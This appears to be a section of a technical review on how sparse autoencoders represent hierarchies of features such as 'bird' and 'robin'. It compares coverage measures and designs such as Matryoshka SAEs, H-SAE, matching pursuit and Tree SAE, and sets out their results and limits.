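Masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the latents' values as well as whether they fire. It treats the values of two latents over many tokens as two vectors and computes the cosine between them, keeping only the tokens on which one of the latents is active. The original version does this once for each latent's tokens and takes the larger result, so it doesn't indicate which latent is the parent. To draw trees of latents, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses only the child's tokens:

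$$\frac{\sum_{x:\,c(x)>0} p(x)\,c(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x:\,c(x)>0} p(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{x:\,c(x)>0} c(x)^2}}$$

The score is this cosine multiplied by the child's maximum value and divided by the parent's, and a pair needs a score of at least 0.6.

If every value were 0 or 1, the cosine would be the square root of the coverage. For "bird" and "robin" it would be $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, and a threshold of 0.6 would accept pairs with a coverage of only 36 percent. With real values, the cosine also depends on whether the parent's value rises and falls with the child's. It does not depend on how strongly the parent fires overall, so a "bird" latent that was 100 times weaker on every robin would have the same cosine. The designers hoped that the ratio of maximum values would lower the score of pairs with a barely active latent. But if the maxima come from the whole dataset, the ratio cannot detect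 a parent that is strong elsewhere and weak on the child's tokens.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared four variants of the measure by how many of the resulting pairs also passed the paper's own additional test. The variant with values of 0 and 1 and no scaling did best, and the one with real values and scaling did worst, so the more elaborate measure seems to have no advantage over plain coverage.

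Grandien and colleagues go from pairs to a whole graph, using a method from Wittenmayer and colleagues. They weight each of the child's firings by its strength:

$$C(p,c) = \frac{\sum_{x:\,p(x)>0,\;c(x)>0} c(x)}{\sum_{x:\,c(x)>0} c(x)}$$

If "robin" had the value 2 on the nine tokens it shares with "bird" and 0.5 on the tenth, its weighted coverage would be $18/18.5$, or 97 percent. The weighting reduces the effect of misses where the child is weak, but a token where the parent is weak still counts as fully covered.

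They computed this on 500,000 images, ignoring latents that fired on fewer than 20, and linked every pair that scored above 0.9. They then removed small isolated groups and any latent whose children made up at least 5 percent of the dictionary, since such latents are often active on every image and have no real meaning. They also deleted direct links that a longer path made redundant. For example, they would delete the link from "animal" to "robin" if the links from "animal" to "bird" and from "bird" to "robin" remained. For an ordinary TopK SAE trained on the image model CLIP, the graph contained about 2,100 of the 6,144 latents.

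### A concept lattice for words in 2018

The same idea appeared in a competition at SemEval-2018, a workshop on evaluating systems that process meaning, where the task was to find the hypernyms of a given word. Berend, Makrai and Földiák (2018), in *300-sparsans at SemEval-2018 Task 9*, started from word2vec vectors and used sparse coding to write each one as a combination of a few of 200 directions. They treated the directions in a word's combination as the word's attributes.

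They then arranged the words in a concept lattice. Each node pairs a set of words with all the attributes they share, and no other word has all of those attributes. A word's place is the most specific node that contains it. Berend and colleagues expected a hypernym to sit at or above the word it describes, so the narrower word must have every attribute of the broader one. For example, "animal" might use direction 3, "bird" directions 3 and 8, and "robin" directions 3, 8 and 15. The broader word has fewer attributes, just as a broader latent fires on more tokens.

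The full ordering predicted hypernyms poorly. A direct link between two nodes was a better predictor, even when the link ran the wrong way. The researchers therefore gave their classifier only features for words at the same node or at directly linked ones, but these did not help either. On the English task, adding them lowered the mean average precision from 10.3 to 10.1 out of 100. This score is higher when correct answers come near the top of the list. Always listing the most common hypernyms for the type of query scored 9.8.

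Giving the classifier a separate feature for each pair of attributes, one from the query word and one from the candidate hypernym, worked better and raised the score from 10.3 to 12.1. The classifier could then learn from labelled examples which attributes of a word go with which attributes of its hypernyms, even when the two words share none.

The lattice probably failed because exact inclusion breaks as soon as "animal" has one attribute that "robin" lacks. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they built a lattice from SAE latents and sets of tokens in Gemma-2-2B. For pairs of human concepts in which one contains the other, they looked for latents that fired on every token of the larger concept. In 96 percent of the pairs they found none, apart from latents that fired on more than half of all tokens, so they lowered the requirement to 70 percent.

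### What full coverage proves

Coverage relies on the inference that if the "robin" latent fires only when the "bird" latent fires, robins must be a kind of bird. This follows only if the "robin" latent fires on robins in general and the "bird" latent fires only on birds. The requirement on the parent latent is harder to meet, because the child's tokens may be among the parent's weaker activations, which often don't fit the parent's label. Full coverage therefore shows only that one latent's tokens are a subset of another's.

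In some artificial data, features are nested by definition. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic activations, sets a child feature to zero whenever its parent is inactive. It can also multiply the child's value by the parent's value divided by the parent's average, so that a dog-breed feature is stronger when the "dog" feature is. Researchers can use such data to test whether an SAE recovers nested features, but not whether nested latents in a language model form a taxonomy.

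Zhang and colleagues tested that more directly on their pairs of nested latents. A language model wrote a short rule for each latent in a pair. A pair passed if, on unseen tokens, the broader latent's rule matched the narrower latent's tokens and the narrower latent's rule did not match the rest of the broader latent's tokens.

| Share of tokens on which the broader latent fires | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
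|---|---|---|
| under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| over 10% | 37 | 3% |

No pair passed when another latent of the same size replaced the broader one, so nesting is informative when the parent is selective. But 87 percent of the latents that had a parent were in the bottom row, where the inference almost always fails. A list of nested pairs is therefore of little use unless it gives the size of each parent.

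Nesting can also arise where there is no hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on partly overlapping clusters of points in two dimensions. For each cluster, they took the region where every latent that fires on the whole cluster is active. The inner clusters looked like parents only because of their position. Their regions contained 92 to 95 percent of their outer neighbours, while the outer clusters' regions contained 70 to 73 percent of their inner neighbours.

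### A dense latent and a "time" latent

Cao and colleagues closely examined two failures in SAEs trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. One involves latent 3098, which fires on 20 percent of the test tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10 percent of tokens, so latent 3098 is dense. Its decoder direction is close to the first principal component of the activations, and the tokens it fires on share no recognisable meaning. Yet it had perfect coverage of most of the interpretable, non-dense latents.

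The other is latent 1343, which fires mainly on time expressions such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Three latents fired only when it did. Two represent narrower cases of time, and one of these responds to "Monday". The third, latent 15275, fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The "time" latent fires only weakly on these words, but coverage counts any value above zero. A higher cut-off for the parent might remove this pair, but it could also remove some true children, because partial absorption lowers the parent's value on them.

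Both examples come from Tree SAEs, the researchers' own design, which lets a latent fire only when its assigned parent fires. This makes perfect coverage easier to obtain than in an ordinary SAE. Density alone would give latent 3098 a coverage of only about 20 percent. The problem also occurred in a Matryoshka SAE, where a parent covered 98 percent of an unrelated latent's firings. In an ordinary TopK SAE, however, Cao and colleagues inspected five children of one parent and found that all five were related to it.

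### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues propose that a parent should also help to reconstruct the child's concept. Let $d_p$ and $d_c$ be the decoder directions of the two latents and $d_c^*$ the true direction of the child's concept, all of length 1. The reconstruction score is

$$S_{res}(p,c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big).$$

Taking the minimum requires both latents to point towards the concept. A pair counts as parent and child only if its coverage is also high.

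In the earlier three-dimensional example, the "animal" latent has the direction $(1,1,1)$, and the child latent has the direction $(2,-1,-1)$, which is the step from animal to bird. Bird words lie along $(1,0,0)$, the true "bird" direction. This direction has a cosine of 0.82 with the child and 0.58 with the parent, so the score is 0.58. If the parent were a "time" latent at right angles to all three directions, the score would be 0.

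The two latents in this example are orthogonal, so comparing their decoder directions would not reveal the relation. In practice, parents and children are also nearly orthogonal. For pairs with perfect coverage, their absolute cosine was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE, while random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. Comparing the child's encoder with the parent's decoder doesn't reveal the relation either. Cao and colleagues derive that training gives the child's encoder a direction of roughly $d_c - k\,d_p$, where $k = d_p \cdot d_c$. Its dot product with the parent's decoder is then $k - k = 0$, whether or not the pair is genuine.

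They therefore estimate $d_c^*$ with a linear probe that separates the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens. With this probe, the score excluded both bad examples. The dense latent's direction matched the probes for the ten children it covered best so poorly that it ranked only somewhere in the top 20,000 of about 24,600 latents. The "time" latent matched the probes for its two time-related children well, but matched the probe for the political latent much less.

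However, the result depends on how the probe is trained. In the earlier example of absorption, dogs have the activation $f_a + f_d$, other animals have $f_a$, and all other tokens have zero. Subtracting the average activation of all non-dog tokens from that of dogs gives a direction with a cosine of 0.62 with "animal". A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups would use $f_d$ alone, because $f_d$ separates dogs from everything else. Its cosine with "animal" is 0, so a valid pair would fail the test. The probes for GPT-2 evidently kept some of the shared direction, but probes trained another way might not.

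The probe's training labels also come from the child latent's firings, not from an independent list of, say, words for Monday. If the latent fires on the wrong tokens, the "true" direction will be wrong too.

For larger comparisons, Cao and colleagues accept a pair if both latents are among the five that best match the probe. In TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage met this condition more often, and Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that genuine hierarchies meet it. Their argument holds only if higher coverage means a more genuine hierarchy, but their own examples show that coverage can mislead. Comparing the score with independent labels, such as WordNet's, would be a better check.

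The reconstruction score isn't enough by itself to show that one feature is a subclass of another. Latent 4002 fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent number prefixes. It matched the probe for the "Monday" latent better than the "time" latent did, presumably because of the shared spelling, so "Monday" would count as a kind of number prefix if the score were the only test. Cao and colleagues use coverage to exclude such cases.

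### Relations that can pass both tests

The pair "tennis" and "tennis racket", which Grandien and colleagues accept, can pass both tests. If the racket latent fires only when the tennis latent does, the activations on those inputs probably contain a "tennis" direction that the probe can detect. The researchers' graphs also placed eggs under chickens and angels under birds, probably because angels have wings and feathers. Billiards tables and swimming pools came under one latent for "pool", a word used for both in CLIP's training captions. An experimenter who wants only subclasses would have to remove all of these pairs some other way.

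Two different concepts can have exactly the same members, as in philosophers' standard example of animals with hearts and animals with kidneys. Latents for the two would cover each other completely, and one probe direction would detect both, so neither test could show whether either concept is the parent of the other. The same would happen with "bird" and "robin" if every bird in the sample were a robin. A proper subclass requires some tokens on which the parent fires without the child.

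A class can also have several parent classes. For example, "mother" is a subclass of both "woman" and "parent". The graphs of Grandien and colleagues allow this, but a method that keeps only the most selective parent drops the others. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with spelling. The latent for a word's first letter covered 96 percent of two-letter prefixes, compared with 44 percent for the second letter's latent. In one SAE, the latent for W was more selective than the one for T, so words starting with "tw" ended up under W.

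Like coverage, the reconstruction score doesn't distinguish instances ("Paris" and "city") from subclasses ("robin" and "bird"), because the activation for "Paris" could well contain a "city" direction. Determining whether the child feature stands for one thing or many requires information from outside the SAE, such as WordNet's instance labels.

### Subclasses that fail the coverage test

Absorption causes the opposite error. In the count of 1,000 tokens, full absorption would cut the coverage of "robin" by "bird" from 90 percent to 0. A graph that requires 90 percent coverage leaves out such pairs, so a missing link is weak evidence that the model lacks the relation.

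The reconstruction score can stay high despite absorption. In the three-dimensional example, a "bird" latent that had absorbed "animal" would have the direction $(1,0,0)$. Its cosine with the true direction would be 1 and the parent's would still be 0.58, so the score would not change. A high score with low coverage could therefore be a sign of absorption. But "Monday" and the number prefixes also combine a high score with low coverage, so an experimenter would still need to check what the two latents represent.

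## Dictionaries designed to keep broad and narrow features together

Absorption lowers the usual training loss, so several research groups have tried to keep a parent latent active alongside its children by changing the loss or the rule that decides which latents may fire. Each design also assumes a particular definition of hierarchy.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It keeps its latents in a fixed order and treats the start of the list as a smaller dictionary. The smallest dictionary contains the first $m_1$ latents, the next one contains the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full list. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without any latent outside it. If $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the loss in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* is

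$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2$$

plus a standard term that discourages permanently silent latents.

The earlier absorption example shows why this helps. "Animal" was active on 25 percent of tokens, and "dog" was active on 5 percent, always together with "animal". Suppose the inner dictionary has only an "animal" latent and the full dictionary adds a "dog" latent.

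| | Error of the inner dictionary | Error of the full dictionary | L1 penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Absorption | 0.10 | 0 | 0.27 |

If the "animal" latent doesn't fire on dog tokens, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing on them and its error doubles. With $\lambda = 0.1$, absorption lowers the penalty by 0.003 but raises the error by 0.05. Hedging is still possible, because the inner dictionary has no spare latent for "dog". Ignoring the penalty, the combined loss in this example is lowest when the "animal" direction contains about 0.12 times as much "dog" as "animal", half the proportion in a single-latent SAE.

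The design relies on broad concepts reducing the error most when few latents are available. But a concept's effect on the error also depends on how common and how strong it is, so a common narrow concept could come before a rare broad one. The design also doesn't link latents to their parents, so researchers have to look for pairs afterwards, with all the difficulties of activation coverage.

The designers first compared standard and Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with a tree of features, in which a child could occur only with its parent. The parent latents of the standard SAE stopped firing when their children fired, while those of the Matryoshka SAE stayed active. The designers then studied a small four-layer language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding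 latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the broad latent and also had separate ones for Lily and Sue.

Their main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 65,536 latents, with inner dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. They compared the result with six other kinds of SAE, including BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch rather than for each token. The table gives the results at an L0 of 40.

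| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also isolated concepts better, as measured by removing the latents for one class and checking that classifiers for other classes still worked. Training took about 50 percent longer. The Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption with a small loss in reconstruction, but the absorption result is about spelling, so it is only indirect evidence that an "animal" latent would fire on dogs.

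### H-SAE: a small dictionary under each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces the H-SAE, which has the hierarchy built into its structure. The H-SAE follows the geometry of Park and colleagues, in which the vector for "corgi" is the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector from "dog" to "corgi". Kiho Park and Victor Veitch worked on both papers.

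The top level is a TopK SAE that keeps 32 latents per token. Each of its latents has an expert, a tiny SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents that works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions. An expert runs only when its top-level latent fires, and it keeps only its strongest sublatent. If $T$ is the set of top-level latents that fire, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{a} = \sum_{j \in T} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \mathrm{SAE}_j(V_j\, a) \Big).$$

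Here $z_j d_j$ is the top-level latent's usual contribution, $V_j$ maps the activation into the expert's subspace, and $U_j$ maps the expert's output back. The loss also includes one tenth of the top level's error without its experts, so that the top-level latents are useful by themselves. Two further penalties encourage sparsity and discourage duplicate top-level latents.

This design assumes two levels, one parent per child, and siblings that exclude each other within an expert. It also guarantees 100 percent activation coverage, so that coverage isn't evidence that the parent-child pairs are genuine.

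Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than ordinary TopK SAEs and showed less absorption of first-letter features. The H-SAE had some advantage in the reconstruction comparison, because it could add up to 32 sublatents to the 32 ordinary latents that both kinds kept per token.

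Another test compared the eight most active latents on the last token of 1,000 English passages and their French, Spanish and German translations. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary SAE. The H-SAE therefore seems to have fewer duplicate latents for different languages. That is desirable in a category latent, but the comparison doesn't test the hierarchy.

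The evidence that the hierarchy is meaningful is a set of examples. A latent for marriage has sublatents for marriage, engagement and divorce. A latent for airports has sublatents for US airports, airport size and the token "airport". A latent for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford. Of these, only US airports are clearly a subclass of the parent. Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, and a divorce is the end of a marriage. The researchers also chose examples in which the sublatent was strongly active. When they trained an H-SAE on Gemma's unembeddings, most sublatents were only weakly active, so the examples don't show how often an expert contains sensible refinements.

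### Matching pursuit: fitting what is left over

Matching pursuit is an older algorithm that picks directions one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned it into an SAE encoder, which they call MP-SAE. It works as follows:

1. Start with the whole activation as the residual.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
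3. Add that latent's contribution to the reconstruction and subtract it from the residual.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, or until the residual is small enough.

After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the direction that the algorithm just used. The designers chose this procedure to suit what they call conditional orthogonality, in which concepts at different levels of a hierarchy have orthogonal directions but concepts at the same level may overlap.

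In the earlier three-dimensional example, "robin" has the activation $(3,0,0)$. Suppose the dictionary has an "animal" latent along $(1,1,1)$ and a latent for the step from animal to bird along $(2,-1,-1)$, both scaled to length 1. Their dot products with the activation are about 1.7 and 2.4. The algorithm picks the bird step first, leaving the residual $(1,1,1)$. The "animal" latent then reconstructs that residual exactly, so both latents fire, as a hierarchy requires.

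The outcome changes if the dictionary has a single "bird" latent along $(1,0,0)$. Its dot product is 3, so the algorithm picks it first, nothing remains to reconstruct, and "animal" never fires. An ordinary SAE has to learn an encoder that keeps the parent latent off when a child latent applies. Matching pursuit does this automatically once a child latent includes the parent's direction, so one might expect it to produce more absorption than an ordinary SAE.

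*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that, on artificial trees, MP-SAE preserved both the overlap among siblings and the separation between levels, while existing designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, did not. MP-SAE also found richer structure in the image models CLIP and DINOv2. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), uses handwritten digits to argue that ordinary SAEs have trouble extracting correlated features.

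Results on text are less favourable. The LessWrong post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* compares MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using about 32,000 latents and L0 values of 85 and 265. The MP-SAEs reconstructed best but did worse on k-sparse probes across more than 140 datasets and much worse on absorption. The Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worst and had the least absorption. The post's author calls the analysis not rigorous, but Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, where MP-SAEs reconstructed best and did worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting.

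The post suggests that the two results are connected. Absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with the same number of active latents, so an encoder that absorbs more easily should also reconstruct better.

### A feature forest with learned parents

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, treat feature splitting as information about a hierarchy rather than a fault. They call their design HSAE, but to avoid confusion with H-SAE, this report calls it the feature forest, after their term for what it produces. It has four SAEs, trained together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each reconstructs the activation by itself, and a latent can have one parent in the next smaller SAE.

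Training adds a penalty for each parent $p$ with children $C(p)$:

$$\Big\| f_p(a) - \sum_{c \in C(p)} f_c(a) \Big\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is a latent's value multiplied by its decoder direction. Training also swaps a parent's contribution for the sum of its children's at random, at a rate of 5 percent. Every 5,000 steps, each latent takes as its parent the latent in the smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction. The 20 percent of latents with the weakest match have no parent.

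The penalty treats a parent and its children as alternative descriptions of the same thing, but in an H-SAE their contributions add up. This conflicts with the geometry of Park and colleagues. For "robin", an "animal" latent would contribute $(1,1,1)$ and a "bird" latent $(3,0,0)$, so the penalty would be $4 + 1 + 1 = 6$ for a valid pair. It would be zero only if the two contributions were identical, which would leave out whatever distinguishes birds. The penalty's weight is only 0.01, which limits its effect.

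Luo and colleagues tested the design on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. For comparison, they trained four SAEs separately and linked them afterwards with the same similarity rule. They predicted that a parent would fire whenever at least one of its children did, and measured the mismatch between this prediction and the parent's actual firings. The mismatch was 21.3 for the full design and 29.7 without the penalty. The random swaps lowered it by only 0.9.

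Training rewards this kind of agreement, so the improvement is unsurprising. In a more independent check, a language model used the top examples for both latents in a pair to judge whether their relationship was hierarchical. It accepted more pairs from the feature forest than from the separate SAEs. But the examples again mix different relations. Under a latent for time, one branch for the daily timescale has children for "today" and "tonight", for "day", and for morning and afternoon, which are parts of a day rather than kinds of day.

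The forest also reduced the absorption of first letters in large dictionaries. With 16,384 latents, it scored 0.92 and the separately trained SAE scored 0.84 (higher is better), while both explained about 71 percent of the variance. With 2,048 latents, where absorption is rarer, the forest had no advantage. Its designers acknowledge that a child latent can still fire without its parent.

### Tree SAE: children that fire only with their parent

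In the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues, each latent belongs to a layer of the tree and can have a parent in an earlier layer. If the parent is inactive, the child's value becomes zero. The loss resembles that of a Matryoshka SAE because it requires the first layer to reconstruct the activation alone, the first two layers to reconstruct it together, and so on.

The gating ensures that the parent is active whenever the child is. The loss pushes the parent to help reconstruct the child's concept, which is the researchers' second condition for a genuine pair. In a simplified case with one parent and one child, they show that the loss also allows the parent to learn the child's concept itself, leaving the child with nothing to add.

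Under strict gating, a child whose parent is rarely active almost never fires, so it learns little. Training therefore moves children that have not fired for 10 million tokens, with priority to parents that have a large accumulated error on the tokens where they fire. These moves happen every 3,000 steps at first and less often later. If three parents have accumulated errors of 60, 30 and 10, for example, the best allocation of six children is four to the first parent, two to the second and none to the third, so that there are at least 15 units of error per child. A concept can receive many children because it is common or hard to reconstruct, even if it has few subclasses.

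The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and both were better than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than the other two. More of their parent-child pairs met both of the researchers' conditions, but Tree SAEs were designed specifically to meet those conditions. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 percent of the time, which is consistent with distinct subclasses but also with unrelated concepts.

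Cao and colleagues report that tree SAEs have more dead latents than other designs, even with reallocation, and that some of the assigned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition.

### Six scores for a hierarchy

The designs are hard to compare because each group used its own tests. Grandien and colleagues applied the same scores to six kinds of SAE: TopK, H-SAE, MP-SAE, two versions of Matryoshka, and EWG-SAE, which divides its latents into groups with different sparsity penalties. One Matryoshka version nests dictionary sizes, as above, while the other nests sparsity levels by reconstructing each activation from the 64 strongest latents, then from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144. The loss for this version gives more weight to the sparser reconstructions.

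H-SAE has a built-in tree. For the other methods, the researchers used the graphs based on weighted activation coverage. To measure how specific each latent is without human labels, they calculated the average similarity between the images that activate it, giving more weight to stronger activations. A latent for robins should have a higher average than a latent for animals, because pictures of robins look more alike.

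| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Abstractness | The share of pairs in which the parent is less specific than the child |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the typical images of a parent's children are to each other |
| Implication | The activation coverage of the child by the parent |
| Dominance | The share of joint firings on which the parent's value is at least as high as the child's |
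| Refinement | The share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires |
| Conditional correlation | The rank correlation between the parent's value and that of its strongest child, on images where at least one child fires |

As a check, Grandien and colleagues treated the classes of ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs, as latents. ImageNet's known hierarchy scored 0.94 for abstractness, which supports using this score to recognise a real taxonomy.

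Dominance is a more doubtful measure. In the matching-pursuit example, the "bird" step had a higher value on "robin" than the "animal" latent did, so that ideal pair would score zero on dominance. The researchers themselves mention that a model's confidence that a picture shows an egg may reasonably be higher than its confidence that the egg came from a chicken. Conditional correlation avoids part of the problem because it doesn't require the parent's values to be higher than the child's.

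### Shallow hierarchies and soft absorption

The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. Depth 1 is the top of the hierarchy, so a latent at depth 3 has at least two levels above it.

| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Latents at depth 3 or more | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 11.0% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 2 | 10.7% |
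| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | 11.5% |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |

Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The ordinary TopK SAE did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, so sensible groups can appear without hierarchical design. Its firing patterns were less consistent, and its child features rarely fired when their parent features did.

Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had many latents at depth 3 or more, with 315 on DINOv2 and 588 on image patches in the Gemma-4 E2B model. But the latents became clearly more specific only between the first and second levels. About 1,700 of its CLIP latents also fired together with a sibling on more than half of the images where either fired. Some of the deeper branches may therefore separate near-duplicates rather than subclasses.

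H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its children always fired with their parents, but the images that activated a typical child were hardly more alike than random ones. Its abstractness score was close to zero, meaning the parents were nearly always more specific than their children. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either.

MP-SAE produced no hierarchy on CLIP because its latents rarely fired together. When the researchers built the graph with masked cosine similarity instead, the parent was less specific than the child in only 3 percent of pairs, and it fired only 12 percent of the time when the child did.

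Grandien and colleagues also identified soft absorption, in which the parent still fires but weakens as the child strengthens. Suppose a "robin" latent has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images, and the "bird" latent has the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. Implication is 100 percent, so a coverage test would not detect the problem, but dominance is 50 percent and the conditional correlation is −1. Someone who used the "bird" value to measure how clearly an image shows a bird would rank the clearest robin last.

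The conditional correlation was positive on average for every kind of SAE, but every kind also had a substantial number of parents with a negative correlation. Keeping only pairs with high coverage removes ordinary (hard) absorption from a graph but leaves soft absorption.

The encoder in Chanin and colleagues' proof suggests that partial and hard absorption result from the same subtraction. The "animal" latent subtracts a fraction $\delta$ of the "dog" direction, so if "animal" has strength 1 and "dog" has strength $s$, the latent's value is $1 - \delta s$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the value falls from 0.75 to 0.25 as $s$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5, which is partial absorption. It reaches zero at $s = 2$, which would be hard absorption.

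All these results come from images, so applying them to text is an inference. The subtraction does not depend on the kind of data, and the main trends were similar for CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4. Gemma-4 is a language model that also accepts images, but the researchers used its activations at image positions only.

Images also differ from text in a relevant way. One picture can show a robin, a gull and a penguin, whereas a token usually names one thing. A formula from Jinyuan Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, shows why this could matter. Suppose $k$ children of one parent are active at once, and each adds a part with squared length $\alpha^2$ that the parent latent cannot reconstruct. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the parent alone costs $\lambda + k\alpha^2$, while separate child latents cost $k\lambda$. The parent is cheaper when

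$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two children and falls towards $\alpha^2$ as the number of children, $k$, grows. There is no threshold for a single child, because using the child latent alone always gives a lower loss. A general "bird" latent can therefore reduce the loss on a picture of several birds but not on the word "robin".

Jinyuan Zhang also measured the gap between parent and child decoder directions for families of WordNet concepts, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, in SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M. The gaps followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 on families kept out of the first analysis. Families with randomised siblings did not show this pattern. The decoder directions of SAEs for text can therefore reflect real word families. The measure does not include how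 strongly the latents fire, so it cannot show whether soft absorption is common in text.

### Why the results disagree

H-SAE and matching pursuit both did well in their designers' papers and poorly in later comparisons.

| Design | Designers' results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | On text: better reconstruction, less absorption and some sensible examples | On images: children without clear meanings, and parents more specific than their children |
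| MP-SAE | On artificial data: faithful recovery of a known tree. On images: richer structure | On text: the best reconstruction but more absorption than TopK. On images: no usable hierarchy |

The results for matching pursuit conflict mostly because the studies used different metrics. The experiments on artificial trees measured whether the learned directions had the right angles between them, while the later studies measured whether a parent latent fires when it should, and an SAE can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The type of data is a less likely explanation, since the poor results include two language models as well as images. The later studies do confirm that matching pursuit reconstructs well.

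The conflict over H-SAE is harder to resolve because the two studies used different data, H-SAE sizes and tests. Muchane and colleagues took many of their examples from an H-SAE with about 16,000 experts, while Grandien and colleagues used 361 experts to keep the total number of latents close to that of the other SAEs. Both ran 32 experts on each input, so the average expert ran on about 0.2 percent of tokens in the larger H-SAE and about 9 percent of images in the smaller one. A latent that fires on 9 percent of images may be too broad for 16 sublatents to divide sensibly.

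The designers' quantitative tests didn't measure whether a child feature was narrower than its parent, so they would not have detected meaningless children either. Scoring the large H-SAE's features on text, for how abstract they are and how similar siblings are to each other, would show whether the problem lies in the design or in the smaller version.

A small dictionary may also have hurt the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, whose abstractness was close to chance on images. Its smallest dictionary had 96 latents, compared with 2,048 in the Gemma experiments, and small dictionaries are prone to hedging. Its low absorption on text is much better established, because both the LessWrong post and Cao and colleagues found it again.

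### Whose taxonomy the tree describes

Some properties of these trees are the designer's choices, not discoveries about the language model. Every concept in an H-SAE has the same number of children, whether it is "marriage" or "airport". In the feature forest, each level has twice as many latents as the one above, and 80 percent of those latents have parents, so parents have 1.6 children on average at every level. In H-SAE, the feature forest and Tree SAE, a child has only one parent, so "mother" could not go under both "woman" and "parent".

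The concepts that fill the tree depend on the model's activations. If a latent for robins ends up under one for birds, the two must at least have something in common that training can use. But that could be a shared topic or a part-whole relation, as with Stanford and the Bay Area. A tree can also satisfy the firing rule perfectly with children that mean almost nothing, as happened with the H-SAE on images.

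The feature forest's advantage over separately trained SAEs is also hard to interpret. Joint training may recover pairs that absorption would otherwise hide, or it may create agreement between latents that are not related in the model being studied. The judgements from the language model used as a judge slightly favour the first explanation, but the penalty had already shaped the latents being judged, and the question was about hierarchy in general rather than subclasses specifically.

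A better control would be to train the same design with random, fixed parents. If it reconstructed just as well and had equally plausible parent-child pairs, the learned links would add little. Another would be to train the original design several times and check whether "robin" is consistently placed under "bird". Grandien and colleagues found that the size and depth of their hierarchies were stable over three runs, but hierarchies of the same size and depth could contain different pairs. The invented taxonomies of Sobotka and colleagues would allow a stricter test, because the correct tree is known and the model could have learned it only from the added text.

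Until such controls exist, a pair from a Matryoshka SAE is better evidence than a pair from a design with built-in links. The Matryoshka loss doesn't require a particular "robin" latent to fire with a particular "bird" latent. If the two consistently fire together, and the "bird" latent is selective, the pattern more likely comes from the model's activations than from a rule in the SAE.

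## Features for the relation itself

A dictionary can have latents for "bird" and "robin" that nest perfectly, yet have no latent for "is a kind of". In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) searched for relation latents directly. They found sets of 256 latents that strongly affect a probe's output for the relation, but no single latent that represents it. They did not test whether these sets affect the model's own answers.

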